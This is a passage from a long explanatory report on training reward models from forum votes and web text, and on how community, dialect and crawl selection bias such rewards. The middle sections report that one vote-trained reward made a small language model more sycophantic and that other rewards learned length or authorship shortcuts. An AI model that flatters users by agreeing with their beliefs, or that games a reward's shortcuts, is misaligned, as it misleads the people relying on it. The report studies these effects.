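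Information about time helps predict which comments get more votes. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of predicting which of two comments had the higher net vote in 45 subreddits. An ordinary vote reward, which used only the post and the comment, was right in 80.9% of cases. A version that also used information about time was right in 83.7%. This is a correlation, since different kinds of people may post at different times, but it shows that the text alone leaves out something about how votes come in.

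The same models, trained on data from 2022, did much worse on comments from January 2023. The ordinary vote reward fell to 56.2% and the version with time information to 68.0%. Taste can hardly have changed that much so quickly, so the earlier figures probably overstate how well either model would do in use. The problem is hard to fix with fresh data, because the last public, licensed collection of Reddit posts dates from early 2023.

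Votes also influence later votes. Reddit shows each comment's score, and a high score makes further upvotes more likely, according to a 2013 study by Lev Muchnik and colleagues that Stanford cites. Keeping only the pairs in which the later reply won does not remove this effect, because a late reply that gets a few quick votes can benefit from it too. Stanford therefore warns that the labels may differ from what people would choose if they voted without seeing the score.

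If early votes attract more votes, a wide margin need not mean a strong preference. Wang and colleagues grouped their Stack Exchange pairs by margin and trained on each group separately. Training on pairs that differed by eleven or more votes gave a higher score on RewardBench than training on pairs that differed by one or two (85.2% versus 79.9%), but a lower score on RM-Bench (71.1% versus 75.2%). Stanford, by contrast, found that training only on cooking pairs where the winner had at least twice the loser's score improved predictions of most other votes in the same subreddit. Wide margins may be good evidence of how a community will vote without being better evidence of what makes a good answer.

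Site rules and moderators determine what voters can compare. Very short replies are rare on Stack Exchange, which Wang and colleagues attribute to moderation. Li, Sclar and colleagues report a correlation between wordiness and votes of 0.12 in AskHistorians, a heavily moderated subreddit where answers should cite sources, and −0.06 in HighQualityGifs, a subreddit for animated images. Both correlations are small, but rewards trained on the two subreddits would learn opposite preferences about length.

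Voters also rarely see replies that have nothing to do with the question, so a reward model trained only on votes has little chance to learn to rank such replies low. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) trained a 220-million-parameter reward model on Stack Exchange votes and had it rank the real answers to a question among about 40 answers to related questions. Their measure gives 100 when the right answer comes first, 50 when it comes second, 33 when third, and so on. The model averaged 31. When they added answers to related questions to the training data as rejected responses, the average rose to 64.

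Rosset and colleagues also found that the reward trained only on votes gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. On WebGPT, a set of paired answers with human labels, it agreed with the labels 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Some of this may come from the model's small size, since Wang and colleagues' much larger models got better at spotting irrelevant answers. But forum voters compare replies written by people, and a developer who uses the reward to train a chatbot needs it to compare text written by machines.

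Approval can also favor wrong answers. Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, trained a reward on about 400,000 Reddit comments, counting a comment as a success if its score reached 40% of its parent comment's. They used this reward to train six language models. After training on ordinary chat prompts, all six did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scott and Roberts say this happened in every condition and conclude that the problem lies in the reward. But in their table, three models got worse and three got better after training on Reddit conversations instead.

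### Telling the reward which community voted

Suppose a developer pools votes from two communities that disagree. In the larger one, which supplies 70% of the pairs, answer A beats answer B 80% of the time. In the smaller one, A wins only 20% of the time. Across all the pairs, A wins

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward that fits these pairs gives A a score about 0.49 higher than B. Best-of-N will then pick A whenever both are available, for everyone, including users from the community that preferred B four times out of five. The small margin in the scores is the only trace of the disagreement.

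One way around this is to tell the model whose votes it is predicting. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) puts the subreddit's name in front of each question. Its dataset has about 1.4 million pairs of replies from 187 subreddits in five subject areas, again keeping only pairs in which the later reply overtook the earlier one, here with at least twice as many upvotes. Subreddits about gender and sexuality supply 52% of the pairs and history subreddits 2%. If a developer trained a single reward on all the pairs, each community's weight would depend on its share of them, and so on how much it posts and votes and which communities the researchers chose. Reweighting could change the shares, but the result would still be one score for everybody.

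Kumar and colleagues first trained reward models with and without the name. Accuracy is in percent:

| Subject | Without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| Finance | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| Politics | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| History | 64.1 | 65.2 |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3 | 64.5 |

These gains of 0.1 to 1.2 points are surprisingly small if communities want different things. One reason may be that the community is often clear from the question. Another is that both replies in each pair were posted in the same subreddit, so both probably suit it already. The data almost never include two communities' judgments of the same pair of replies, which is where the community's name should matter most.

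The subreddit's name made more difference when a model had to write an answer. Kumar and colleagues trained language models directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, and asked GPT-4 which answer would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. Models given the name beat models without it 55% to 62% of the time, depending on the subject. Answers written with the right name also beat answers written with a random subreddit's name 52% to 59% of the time.

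Human judges gave a similar result in a smaller test covering eight subreddits. They preferred the answer from the model given the subreddit's name 46.5% of the time and the other answer 37.1% of the time, and called the rest ties. The gap was largest for the Conservative subreddit, at 50.6% to 27.6%. But the judges were guessing how a community would vote, and only 58% of them used that subreddit even occasionally. They also agreed only moderately.

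Even a single subreddit's votes combine the preferences of many people. Reddit does not publish individual votes, so Kumar and colleagues had to treat each community as if its members agreed. A model like this also needs someone to specify which community's preferences to use. A person asking a chatbot about immigration has not said whether they want the answer that conservatives or liberals would upvote, and Kumar and colleagues warn that a model that guesses may tell people only what their group already believes.

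Later work adds evidence that communities differ. Li, Sclar and colleagues built a reward model that estimates 19 traits of a comment, such as humor, politeness and regard for tradition, and learns how much each one matters in a given context. It reached 84.9% accuracy across the 45 subreddits, 1.2 points better than the version with time information alone. Supportiveness mattered most in a subreddit for people with narcissistic parents, and sarcasm mattered most in MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories of following orders to the letter. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model with no training on these votes, predicted the winner only 57.9% of the time.

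A reward that predicts votes better is not always a better reward for training. Scott and Roberts gave their reward the subreddit's name and the time of posting, and the chance that it would score a successful comment above an unsuccessful one rose from 75.0% to 77.2%. They then trained Falcon-1B, a small language model, with each version of the reward. Before this training, the model scored 0.48 on a measure of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The original reward lowered the score to 0.38, but the one with the extra information raised it to 0.59. Results were mixed for a second small model. Scott and Roberts think the extra information let the reward predict votes without evaluating the reply. They added the name and the time together, so their experiment cannot show which one raised the score.

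Other recent projects rely on Reddit. *CommunityBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out a community's norms and finds that current models have limited ability to do so. *RedditPersona* (2026) provides tools for fine-tuning language models to particular communities.

In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) train a model for a community without using vote counts. They convert each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. For a new question, they find the most similar past discussions in that community and take the replies the community accepted, meaning those that stayed up or drew engagement. A new reply scores well if it lies close to many of these. An accepted reply at distance d contributes exp(−d²/2), where d is in units that the method sets from the data, and the score rises with the average contribution. A new reply at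 distances 1, 1 and 3 from three accepted replies averages 0.41, while one at distance 2 from all three averages 0.14.

Gerard and Volkova report that human annotators and subject experts preferred the resulting models' answers to those of models trained or prompted in more usual ways. They tried the method where hiring annotators would be difficult, including in support forums for people with eating disorders. They also warn that "behavioral acceptance should not be treated as normative endorsement or consent". In such a forum, a reply can stay up because members agree with it or because no moderator was there to remove it, and the method would treat both as the community's norm. It would also give a low score to a helpful reply unlike anything in the archive.

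## When common writing scores higher

A score for closeness to past replies favors whatever a forum's members usually write, and a likelihood reward favors common text in general. Whether a continuation reward also favors common text depends mainly on the rejected text. If the reward compares real continuations with random passages, common writing should, in the ideal case, have no advantage unless the prompt contains clues about who wrote it. With other kinds of rejected text, the reward can favor either common or uncommon writing.

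### The ideal continuation score

Let P(r | p) be the probability that text r follows prompt p in the corpus, and Q(r) the probability that the negative sampler supplies r as rejected text. For two texts r and r′, comparisons in which r is chosen and r′ rejected occur in proportion to P(r | p)Q(r′). The reverse comparisons occur in proportion to P(r′ | p)Q(r). Training does best when the Bradley–Terry formula gives r a chance of winning equal to its share of these comparisons, which requires

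s(p, r) − s(p, r′) = log [P(r | p) / Q(r)] − log [P(r′ | p) / Q(r′)].

One formula satisfies this for every pair of texts:

s(p, r) = log P(r | p) − log Q(r) + c(p).

The constant c(p) is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it never changes which answer wins.

In an earlier example, "is blue" had a probability of 0.30 after "The color of the sky", and "is grey" had 0.06. Suppose random passages begin with these words with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001. Then "is blue" wins five comparisons in seven, and its ideal score is 0.92 higher, compared with 1.61 higher under a likelihood reward. The lead is smaller under the continuation reward because "is blue" is also more common after other prompts.

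Yueying Li and four colleagues, all of whom also worked on the continuation reward of Fan and colleagues, prove a version of this result in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. Their training compares chosen and rejected responses across different prompts, so the same constant applies to every prompt. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the same kind of ratio for a reward that separates a teacher model's answers from rejected ones.

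The proof assumes unlimited data and a score that can be any function of the prompt and response. It also assumes that the chosen and rejected texts are drawn independently, and that any text that can appear as one can also appear as the other. Without this last condition, a text that was only ever chosen would have an infinite ideal score. Yueying Li's team concedes that its own experiments break both this condition and independence. For example, the rejected text is an edited copy of the chosen one in one of every eight comparisons.

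When the rejected texts are random passages from the same corpus, the ideal score measures the ratio of a text's probability after the prompt to its probability in general. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information. The likelihood reward that Li and colleagues derived ranks answers by log P(r | p) alone, without adjusting for how common an answer is elsewhere.

A vote reward estimates neither quantity, so a phrase that few people write can still win if voters like it.

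### Two communities and one topic

A corpus mixes the writing of many communities. If c stands for a community, then

P(r | p) = Σ_c P(c | p) P(r | p, c),

where P(c | p) is the probability that the writer belongs to c, given the prompt.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Community A wrote 95% of the corpus and community B wrote 5%. Both write about one topic equally often but prefer different phrases for the same thing. On this topic, A uses phrase a with probability 0.20 and phrase b with probability 0.01. B uses a with probability 0.02 and b with probability 0.30. Neither phrase occurs in texts on other topics.

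A neutral prompt reveals the topic but nothing about the writer. After it,

P(a | p) = 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.191,

P(b | p) = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0245.

The likelihood reward is higher for phrase a by log(0.191 / 0.0245), or 2.05, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to an 89% chance of winning. If the topic makes up 1% of the corpus, each phrase is 100 times as likely after this prompt as in a random passage, so the two phrases tie under the continuation reward.

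Other prompts contain clues about the writer, such as dialect. Because Q does not depend on the prompt, the continuation reward always shifts the comparison by the same 2.05 in favor of b:

| Prompt | Likelihood reward | Continuation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | favors a by 2.05 | tie |
| 99% likely to be A's | favors a by 2.73 | favors a by 0.68 |
| 60% likely to be B's | favors b by 0.69 | favors b by 2.75 |

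The continuation reward favors b when the probability that a member of B wrote the prompt is above 5%, B's share of the corpus. The likelihood reward favors b only when that probability is above 40%. Members of B therefore have to write much more recognisably before the likelihood reward favors their own phrase.

The tie also depends on neither phrase occurring in texts on other topics. If such texts doubled a's overall frequency, its continuation score would fall by log 2, or about 0.69, and b would win on the neutral prompt by that amount. A continuation reward can therefore penalise a phrase just because it is used in many contexts.

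### Changing the rejected text

With the same two communities and the same neutral prompt, a developer can get very different rewards by changing only the negative sampler:

| Rejected text | Advantage of a over b |
|---|---|
| None (likelihood reward) | 2.05 |
| Random passages from the whole corpus | 0 |
| Random passages, half from each community | 2.40 |
| Random passages from A only | −0.94 |
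| The chosen text with one phrase swapped for the other | 2.05 |

Giving both communities an equal share of the rejected text makes matters worse for B, because its phrase then appears much more often as rejected text than as chosen text. To keep the tie, the developer would have to balance the chosen text as well.

The ideal reward can favor a dialect even when that dialect makes up the same share of the chosen and rejected texts. Yueying Li's team demonstrates this for length, and their example also works for dialect. Suppose the chosen and rejected texts are each half in dialect A and half in dialect B. Among the chosen texts, 80% of those about cooking are in A and 80% of those about cars are in B, while among the rejected texts these proportions are reversed. The ideal reward then favors A by log 16, or 2.77, in answers about cooking, and B by the same amount in answers about cars. Dialect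 doesn't affect the ideal reward only if the chosen and rejected texts have the same mix of dialects for each kind of content.

The swap in the last row of the table restores the full advantage of the likelihood reward. Phrase a appears in the corpus more often than phrase b, so it is the chosen phrase in 89% of the swapped pairs. A developer who made rejected answers by translating web text into another dialect would therefore teach the reward to prefer whichever dialect was more common.

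Swapping is useful when two versions of a statement differ in factual correctness. Yueying Li's team considers a corpus in which the proportion of correct statements is the same for every topic and context. If that proportion is 80%, a likelihood reward scores the correct version of a statement higher by log 4, or 1.39. The ideal continuation reward with random rejected passages scores both versions equally, for the same reason that it scores a and b equally. If the rejected text is instead a copy of the original with its correctness switched, the correct version again scores 1.39 higher, even though one original in five is wrong.

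A developer therefore cannot choose the reward with no majority advantage and expect it to identify true statements. Rejected text that matches the chosen text in style but differs in accuracy could separate the two, and a later section covers this remedy.

### What optimisation does to the minority phrase

Training can turn a modest difference in reward into the near disappearance of a phrase. With a starting model π, a reward R and a drift penalty of weight β, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

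π(answer | prompt) × exp(R / β).

If R is the starting model's own log-probability, this becomes π raised to the power 1 + 1/β (Tomihari and Sato, 2026, *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*). Setting β to 1 therefore squares every probability, then rescales them all to add up to one.

The table gives b's share of the answers that use either phrase, assuming that the starting model uses them as often as the corpus does and that β is 1:

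| Prompt | Before training | With the likelihood reward | With the continuation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.4% | 1.6% | 11.4% |
| 99% likely to be A's | 6.1% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| 60% likely to be B's | 66.7% | 80.0% | 96.9% |

The result depends heavily on the penalty weight. On the neutral prompt, a weight of 10 would leave b with 9.5% under the likelihood reward, while a weight of 0.5 would leave it with 0.2%.

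The continuation reward protects b on a neutral prompt, but in the last row the trained model uses b almost every time, which is much more often than the evidence about the writer justifies. The prompt was only 60% likely to be B's, and even a member of B would sometimes have used a. Optimizing such a reward further could produce a caricature of a community's speech.

Variable spelling further increases the penalty under the likelihood reward. If members of B spelled b in two ways equally often, squaring the two smaller probabilities would leave b with 0.8% on the neutral prompt, half its share with one spelling. Tomihari and Sato prove more generally that, between two equally likely next words, raising whole answers to a power favors the word with the more predictable continuations. A variety with several accepted spellings or many ways of finishing a sentence would therefore be at a disadvantage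 even if its first words were just as common.

A likelihood reward can still be useful. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) argues that a model's most probable answers are often better than its typical ones, and that training on its own probabilities makes those answers easier to produce. Tomihari and Sato show that the gain in true quality depends on the covariance between quality and log-probability, and their experiments on reasoning tasks are consistent with this. The covariance is positive when the probable answer to a mathematics problem is usually the correct one. It is zero when two phrases for the same thing are equally good, and training then reduces variety without improving quality.

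### Evidence from judges and annotators

Language models used as judges provide related evidence, though they involve no reward trained from web text. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) tested such judges on descriptions of data and on grammar correction. They overrated probable text and underrated improbable text, and showing them examples of their own strongest biases reduced the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that a judge that seems to favor its own writing actually scores text higher when it can easily predict that text, whoever wrote it.

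A judge that favors predictable text is sometimes right to do so, since very improbable text is often incoherent. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites work that found the quality of generated text fell when its probability was very high or very low. The bias matters when two texts are equally good but one is less common.

Hired annotators have a similar bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that people comparing answers systematically favor familiar text, and argued that this bias helps explain why models lose variety after training. A reward based on annotators' preferences instead of likelihood would therefore still favor common writing, though it might change whose writing counts as familiar.

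How a reward is computed also matters. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares two kinds of reward trained on the same preference pairs, one computed from a language model's probabilities and one from an added scoring layer. The probability-based kind relied more on superficial cues in individual tokens and often did worse on unfamiliar data. The likelihood rewards described earlier do not use preference pairs, but the result fits the concern that likelihood scores respond to wording as well as meaning.

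### From the ideal score to a trained reward

The tie between a and b holds for an ideal continuation reward, which no developer has. Fan and colleagues trained on about 7,160 slices of text. If 1% of them covered the topic in the example, a would appear in about 14 of the true continuations and b in about two. Reusing each continuation as rejected text or using a larger batch adds comparisons but no new uses of either phrase. Two examples are far too few to learn how b's frequency depends on the prompt, so b's score would depend mostly on what the base model had already learned.

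The rejected text is also less random than the derivation assumes if, as Fan and colleagues expect, it often comes from the same web text as the prompt. Suppose it always came from the prompt's own community. Text from A would then have a as chosen and b as rejected exactly as often as the reverse, and so would text from B. The ideal reward would score the two phrases equally on every prompt, however obvious the writer's community was.

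Real batches probably fall somewhere between this case and fully random passages. A developer who doesn't know the mix cannot work out how strongly the reward should favor answers in the prompt's dialect.

The starting model also has a lasting influence. After their web training, Fan and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-3.2-3B on annotated preference pairs. Overall scores on RewardBench 2 rose by 6.5 points for the base model, about 10 for the web-trained reward model and 13.1 for Meta's instruction-tuned version. The same annotations produced quite different reward models, although the benchmark did not measure whether they differed on dialect.

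### Tests with image captions

Yueying Li's team ran the most direct tests of how rejected text affects a mined reward. They trained only a small scoring layer, or head, on top of Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take both images and text as input. The smallest head had 2,048 trainable parameters. The chosen response was a person's caption for an image, and the rejected one was usually the same caption with something changed, such as a red fence described as blue. No annotator compared the responses, though the team used a labelled benchmark to choose which layer of the model would supply the head's input.

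In one test, all the rejected captions came from other images, the closest equivalent to random web passages. The team trained the whole 2-billion-parameter model on these pairs, and it learned to pick the right caption 99% of the time. But on Multimodal RewardBench, a test of reward models for images and text, it scored 55.9%, while a model trained on altered captions of the same image scored 58.2%. On the benchmark's safety and bias questions, where length has a strong effect, it scored 22.4% and the other model scored 45.1%. The team concludes that unrelated captions strengthened a shortcut based on length and style.

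The ideal score gives no reason to expect this, since captions from the same collection should have similar lengths and styles on both sides. Captions differ from web pages, but the result is a good reason not to assume that using random text as the rejected examples will make a real reward neutral about style.

Changing the underlying model can even reverse a reward head's preference about style. With the main recipe, the head on the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% on the safety and bias questions, and the head on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. In repeated runs, the smaller model's head tended to give longer answers lower scores (a correlation of −0.57), while the larger model's head tended to give them higher scores (0.44). The training pairs did not determine how the reward should treat length, so the direction of the preference depended on the underlying model. The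 same could be true of preferences about dialect, although the team did not test this.

A reward can also learn to recognize who wrote the text. When the team trained the head with human captions as the chosen text and a model's captions as the rejected text, it scored 36.0% on the benchmark, below chance. When it was used to choose among 16 captions, its picks had more invented objects than random picks in all four settings. It had learned to tell a person's writing from a model's, which didn't help it choose between two model-written captions. A developer who took chosen text from one group of websites and rejected text from another would run the same risk.

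The team also compared captions with edited copies that were still true. A likelihood reward preferred the original 91% of the time, while the trained head on the 2-billion-parameter model did so 51% of the time. A model had written the originals, so they were bound to be fairly probable, but a reward based only on accuracy would not have favored them. Likelihood was still useful on a set of difficult questions where the 8-billion-parameter model's most frequent answer was often wrong. Choosing by likelihood was 9.2 points more accurate than taking the most frequent answer, and the trained heads were not significantly better.

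Benchmark scores may not reveal such differences between rewards. The team sorted its altered captions by how much each change affected the score of CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits an image. It then trained one head on the quarter with the largest effects and another on the quarter with the smallest. The paper's abstract calls these sets "disjoint halves", but its account of the experiment describes the top and bottom quarters. The heads scored almost the same on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%.

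On a second benchmark, one head judged 78.4% of the hallucination pairs correctly and the other 72.0%, where hallucination means describing things that are not in the image. On reasoning pairs, the first head scored 56.8% and the second 63.4%. Each head came from a single training run, but with 749 hallucination pairs, a gap of 6.4 points is unlikely to come from the choice of test questions alone. The reasoning gap is less certain because that test had only 317 pairs. Two rewards with the same benchmark score could differ just as much in how they treat dialect, so a developer would have to test for that separately.

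## Who writes the web, and what the crawls collect

In the earlier example of two communities, one wrote 95% of the corpus and the other 5%, and those shares partly determined whose phrases scored higher. Nobody has such figures for the real web. Surveys show who is online and who uses the large sites, but a much smaller group does most of the writing, and crawlers save only part of its writing.

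### Who is online

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, use the internet. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. It is 79% for men and 74% for women, and 82% in cities and 63% in the countryside. ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) found that 36% of people in Africa were online, compared with 88% to 93% in Europe, the Americas and the former Soviet states of the CIS.

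The figures for poor countries are rough. The 2025 edition put low-income countries at 23%, and a rise of nine points in one year probably reflects revised estimates as well as new users.

The gap between rich and poor countries is probably wider in writing for the web than in access to it. In 2025, high-income countries had 39 fixed broadband subscriptions for every 100 people and low-income countries had 0.6, so most people online in the poorest countries must rely on mobile connections. Writing documentation or a long article is hard on a phone, though messages are easy enough.

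### Readers, writers and voters on three sites

About a quarter of US adults use Reddit, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,511 people in the first half of 2026. The table compares Reddit with TikTok, where people mostly post video, so text crawlers collect little from it. The figures are percentages of each group.

| US adults | Reddit | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 12 | 43 |
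| Some college | 27 | 42 |
| College graduate | 36 | 28 |
| White | 25 | 30 |
| Black | 26 | 51 |
| Hispanic | 19 | 53 |
| Asian | 43 | 37 |
| Aged 18–29 | 40 | 65 |
| Aged 65 and over | 6 | 11 |

Black and white adults are about equally likely to use Reddit, but college graduates are three times as likely to use it as people who never went to college. TikTok is more popular among people with less education, and Black and Hispanic adults are far more likely than white adults to use it. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) found a similar racial pattern for Instagram, which is mainly pictures, and WhatsApp, where messages are private. A developer who mines public text therefore misses much of what Black and Hispanic Americans say online.

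The public Reddit data stops in early 2023, so a reward trained on its votes learns from a period when the site's users were more heavily male than in 2026. In Pew's 2021 survey, 18% of adults used Reddit, with rates of 23% among men and 12% among women. By 2026, the rates were 27% and 23%.

Pew asks only whether people ever use a platform. Someone who reads one thread a month counts the same as someone who posts and votes every day, so these figures describe who reads a platform better than who posts or votes on it.

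Wikipedia shows that a site's readers and writers can differ. Volunteers write most of it, and developers use it to train language models (Pew Research Center, 2026). Wiki Education, which works to close gaps in Wikipedia's coverage, cites a Wikimedia Foundation survey in which 14% of editors identified as women. That share has hardly changed since 2008, when a survey of contributors found 13%, according to Wikipedia's article on its community. The gender balance was somewhat more even in a survey not limited to contributors, according to The Signpost (2024), the encyclopedia's volunteer newspaper. A developer who assumed that Wikipedia's writers have the same gender balance as its readers would overestimate how much of the text comes from women.

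For Stack Overflow, the best regular source is its developer survey. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025) had more than 49,000 responses, with 20.4% from the United States, 8.6% from Germany, 7.2% from India and 5.8% from the United Kingdom. India was the only country in the top ten outside Europe and North America. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had fewer responses, at 30,903. The company last asked about gender in 2022, when about 92% of respondents were men and 5% were women.

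The people who fill in this survey may differ from those who write the answers. May, Wachs and Hannák (2019) studied activity on the site and found that women asked relatively more questions and men gave relatively more answers. Men therefore probably have even more influence on a reward based on votes than their share of users suggests. Voters are also a selected group, because the site has traditionally let users upvote only after other users have rewarded something they posted.

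### A few people write most of the text

On most sites, a few members write most of the posts and the rest mainly read. Researchers call this participation inequality. In 2006, the web consultant Jakob Nielsen popularized the rule of thumb that 90% of users only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% write nearly everything.

A small share of users often writes much of a site's content. In four online health communities with about 64,000 members, van Mierlo (2014) found that the most active 1% wrote roughly three quarters of the posts. Pew reported in 2019 that 10% of US adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets by US adults. Priedhorsky and colleagues (2007) found that 0.1% of Wikipedia's editors contributed nearly half of its content, measured by how often people viewed each word.

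Recent account numbers for Wikipedia also suggest that participation is unequal. As of April 2026, it had about 129 million registered accounts, and around 633,000 of them, or one in 200, had made an edit in the previous thirty days. That ratio exaggerates the inequality, since many of the accounts must be abandoned or duplicates.

Participation inequality matters for norms mainly when the heavy writers are not a random sample of the members, which is often the case. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, of whom 300 belong to some group, and the 100 most active members write 80% of the posts. If only 10 of those 100 belong to the group, they supply about 8% of all posts. The group's other 290 members supply about 6%, so a group that makes up 30% of the forum writes about 14% of its posts.

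The skew does not always favor men or the majority. In Pew's 2019 data, women were about half of the less active Twitter users but 65% of the most active tenth. A developer would have to measure the direction of the skew for each site. This is possible for posts, which carry usernames, but much harder for Reddit votes, which are anonymous. Outsiders cannot tell whether a thousand votes across many threads came from a thousand people or mostly from the same fifty.

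Mined rewards normally count texts or votes, so one person who writes 500 posts counts 500 times. Hired annotators are also few, but their employer at least knows how many comparisons each one made.

### Why people write differently from how they speak

Even if everyone wrote the same amount, the web would be a poor record of how people talk, partly because children learn to write in the variety their school treats as standard, and teachers correct the rest. A speaker of AAL who says "he be working" every day may have been marked down for writing it, and may leave it out of anything that looks like formal prose.

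But plenty of dialect survives in informal writing. In an early large study, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) collected 59 million public tweets from 2013 that carried a location. They matched each location to census figures for the neighborhood, then fitted a statistical model that treated every tweet as a mixture of four kinds of language, each associated with the presence of one ethnic group. The model had no list of dialect features, but the tweets it linked most strongly to Black neighborhoods contained far more of the features linguists had already described in AAL, including habitual "be" and phonetic spellings such as "talmbout" for "talking about".

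This is good evidence that people write AAL online in large quantities. It doesn't show how many of the writers were Black, because the census describes neighborhoods, not individual users. People who attach a location to their tweets may also be younger or more urban than other users. Repeating the study would be hard today, since Twitter removed precise locations from most tweets in 2019 and ended free access for researchers in 2023.

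Writers also adjust to their readers. The linguist Allan Bell showed this for speech in 1984 by studying New Zealand newsreaders who worked for two radio stations in the same building. They pronounced words more formally on the station with the higher-status audience. Bell called this audience design.

Pavalanathan and Eisenstein (2015) found that Twitter users used regional and nonstandard words more often in replies addressed to one person, especially someone from the same area, and less often in messages with a hashtag, which strangers could find by searching.

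This creates a problem for anyone who mines the web, because a crawler can read only public pages. People write those pages for the widest audience, so they are least likely to use dialect there. Private messages probably contain much more dialect, but there are good reasons not to collect them.

Some language varieties have little formal writing. Most people in German-speaking Switzerland speak Swiss German at home and at work, but their newspapers and official websites use standard German, and the dialect appears mainly in text messages and chat. Arabic speakers similarly speak a regional Arabic but read the news in standard Arabic. A likelihood reward trained mostly on the standard forms would give the everyday language of millions of people a low score.

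AAL that appears online may come from people who do not speak it. Ilbury (2020) studied tweets by gay men in Britain who used spellings and phrases associated with AAL to play a character, the "sassy queen", not to pass as Black Americans. A corpus stores these tweets in the same form as messages from native speakers, and a reward trained on both could learn to score sassy replies to AAL prompts higher. More AAL features in a corpus therefore do not always help AAL speakers.

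### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl is a small nonprofit that has been saving web pages since 2008 and gives the results away. A typical recent crawl is a sample of two to three billion pages from the web. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, explains how Common Crawl selects them.

The crawler favors sites that many other sites can reach through few links. The measure is harmonic centrality. If d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from site y to site x, then the score of x is

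H(x) = Σ_{y≠x} 1 / d(y, x).

A hypothetical news site that 200 sites link to directly and another 1,000 can reach in two links scores 200 + 1,000/2, or 700. A hypothetical community site that 3 sites link to directly and another 200 can reach in two links scores 103. Common Crawl uses such scores to decide which sites to visit and how many pages to take from each.

Links are a reasonable way to detect spam, because few honest sites link to it. But they also reflect which sites other site owners consider worth mentioning, so a community whose members mostly link to one another gets a low score, however much they write. Baack points out that this makes pages from digitally marginalized groups less likely to enter the archive.

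English is the main language of a little over 40% of the pages in Common Crawl's 2025 crawls, according to the organization's statistics, although fewer than one in five people worldwide speak it. No other language reaches 10%. Hindi, with more than half a billion speakers, accounts for around 0.2%. An automatic detector labels the pages by language but does not distinguish varieties of one language, so Nigerian English, African American Language (AAL) and the English of a London law firm are all counted in the same 40%.

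### Sites that refuse

A site owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file named robots.txt. The file can't block them, but Common Crawl honors the request. For years few owners made one, because the main crawlers belonged to search engines, which sent readers to their sites.

This changed after chatbots became popular. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the robots files and terms of service of about 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training corpora, including C4, which Google made from a 2019 crawl. Between 2023 and 2024, new robots rules closed off sites that held about 5% of C4's text, and 28% of the text from its most important actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the corpus, and a site's terms often forbade what its robots file allowed.

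Refusing crawlers has become easier since then. In mid-2024 Reddit changed its robots.txt file to disallow most crawlers, and it sells access to its posts. Stack Overflow also offers licences to AI developers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

The sites that refuse crawlers also differ systematically from those that allow them. Newspapers and large forums have content to sell and lawyers to protect it, while shops want as many visitors as they can get. If this pattern continues, the share of professional journalism and forum discussion in free crawls will fall, and the share of marketing will rise. Companies that can pay for licences will have a different mixture from researchers who cannot. Old crawls remain available, though, so developers can still get newspaper prose that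 is a few years old.

### Kinds of page and what they treat as good

Biber, Egbert and Davies (2015) had four people classify each of about 48,500 English-language web pages found through a search engine. Roughly 31% were narratives, which included news, sports reports and personal blogs. About 15% described or explained something, 11% gave opinions, 6% were discussions and 2% were instructions. Another 29% mixed several of these. The pages are more than a decade old and came from search results, so the shares may not match a current crawl.

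Automatic classifiers can now sort whole corpora. *Organize the Web* (Wettig et al., 2025) introduced WebOrganizer, which assigns each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The formats include news articles, product pages, tutorials, question-and-answer forums, comment sections and personal blogs. A large language model labelled example pages, and a much smaller model learned to copy its labels. The format labels do not identify who wrote a page.

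The best evidence on who writes the web comes from site owners' descriptions of themselves. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots for English-language sites with an "about" page and found 10.3 million. Its classifier labeled 7.7 million of them as belonging to organizations and 2.6 million as belonging to individuals. Most of the sites that could be assigned a country were American or British, and India ranked third.

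Among the individuals, about two million named at least one role, such as teacher or mother. The largest group, about 1.1 million people, listed a role in arts, design, entertainment, sports or media, followed by 365,000 in computing and mathematics and 308,000 in education and libraries. The groups overlap because people named five or six roles on average and a role such as "designer" can count in more than one group. Still, a plumber or a care worker is much less likely to need a website than a photographer.

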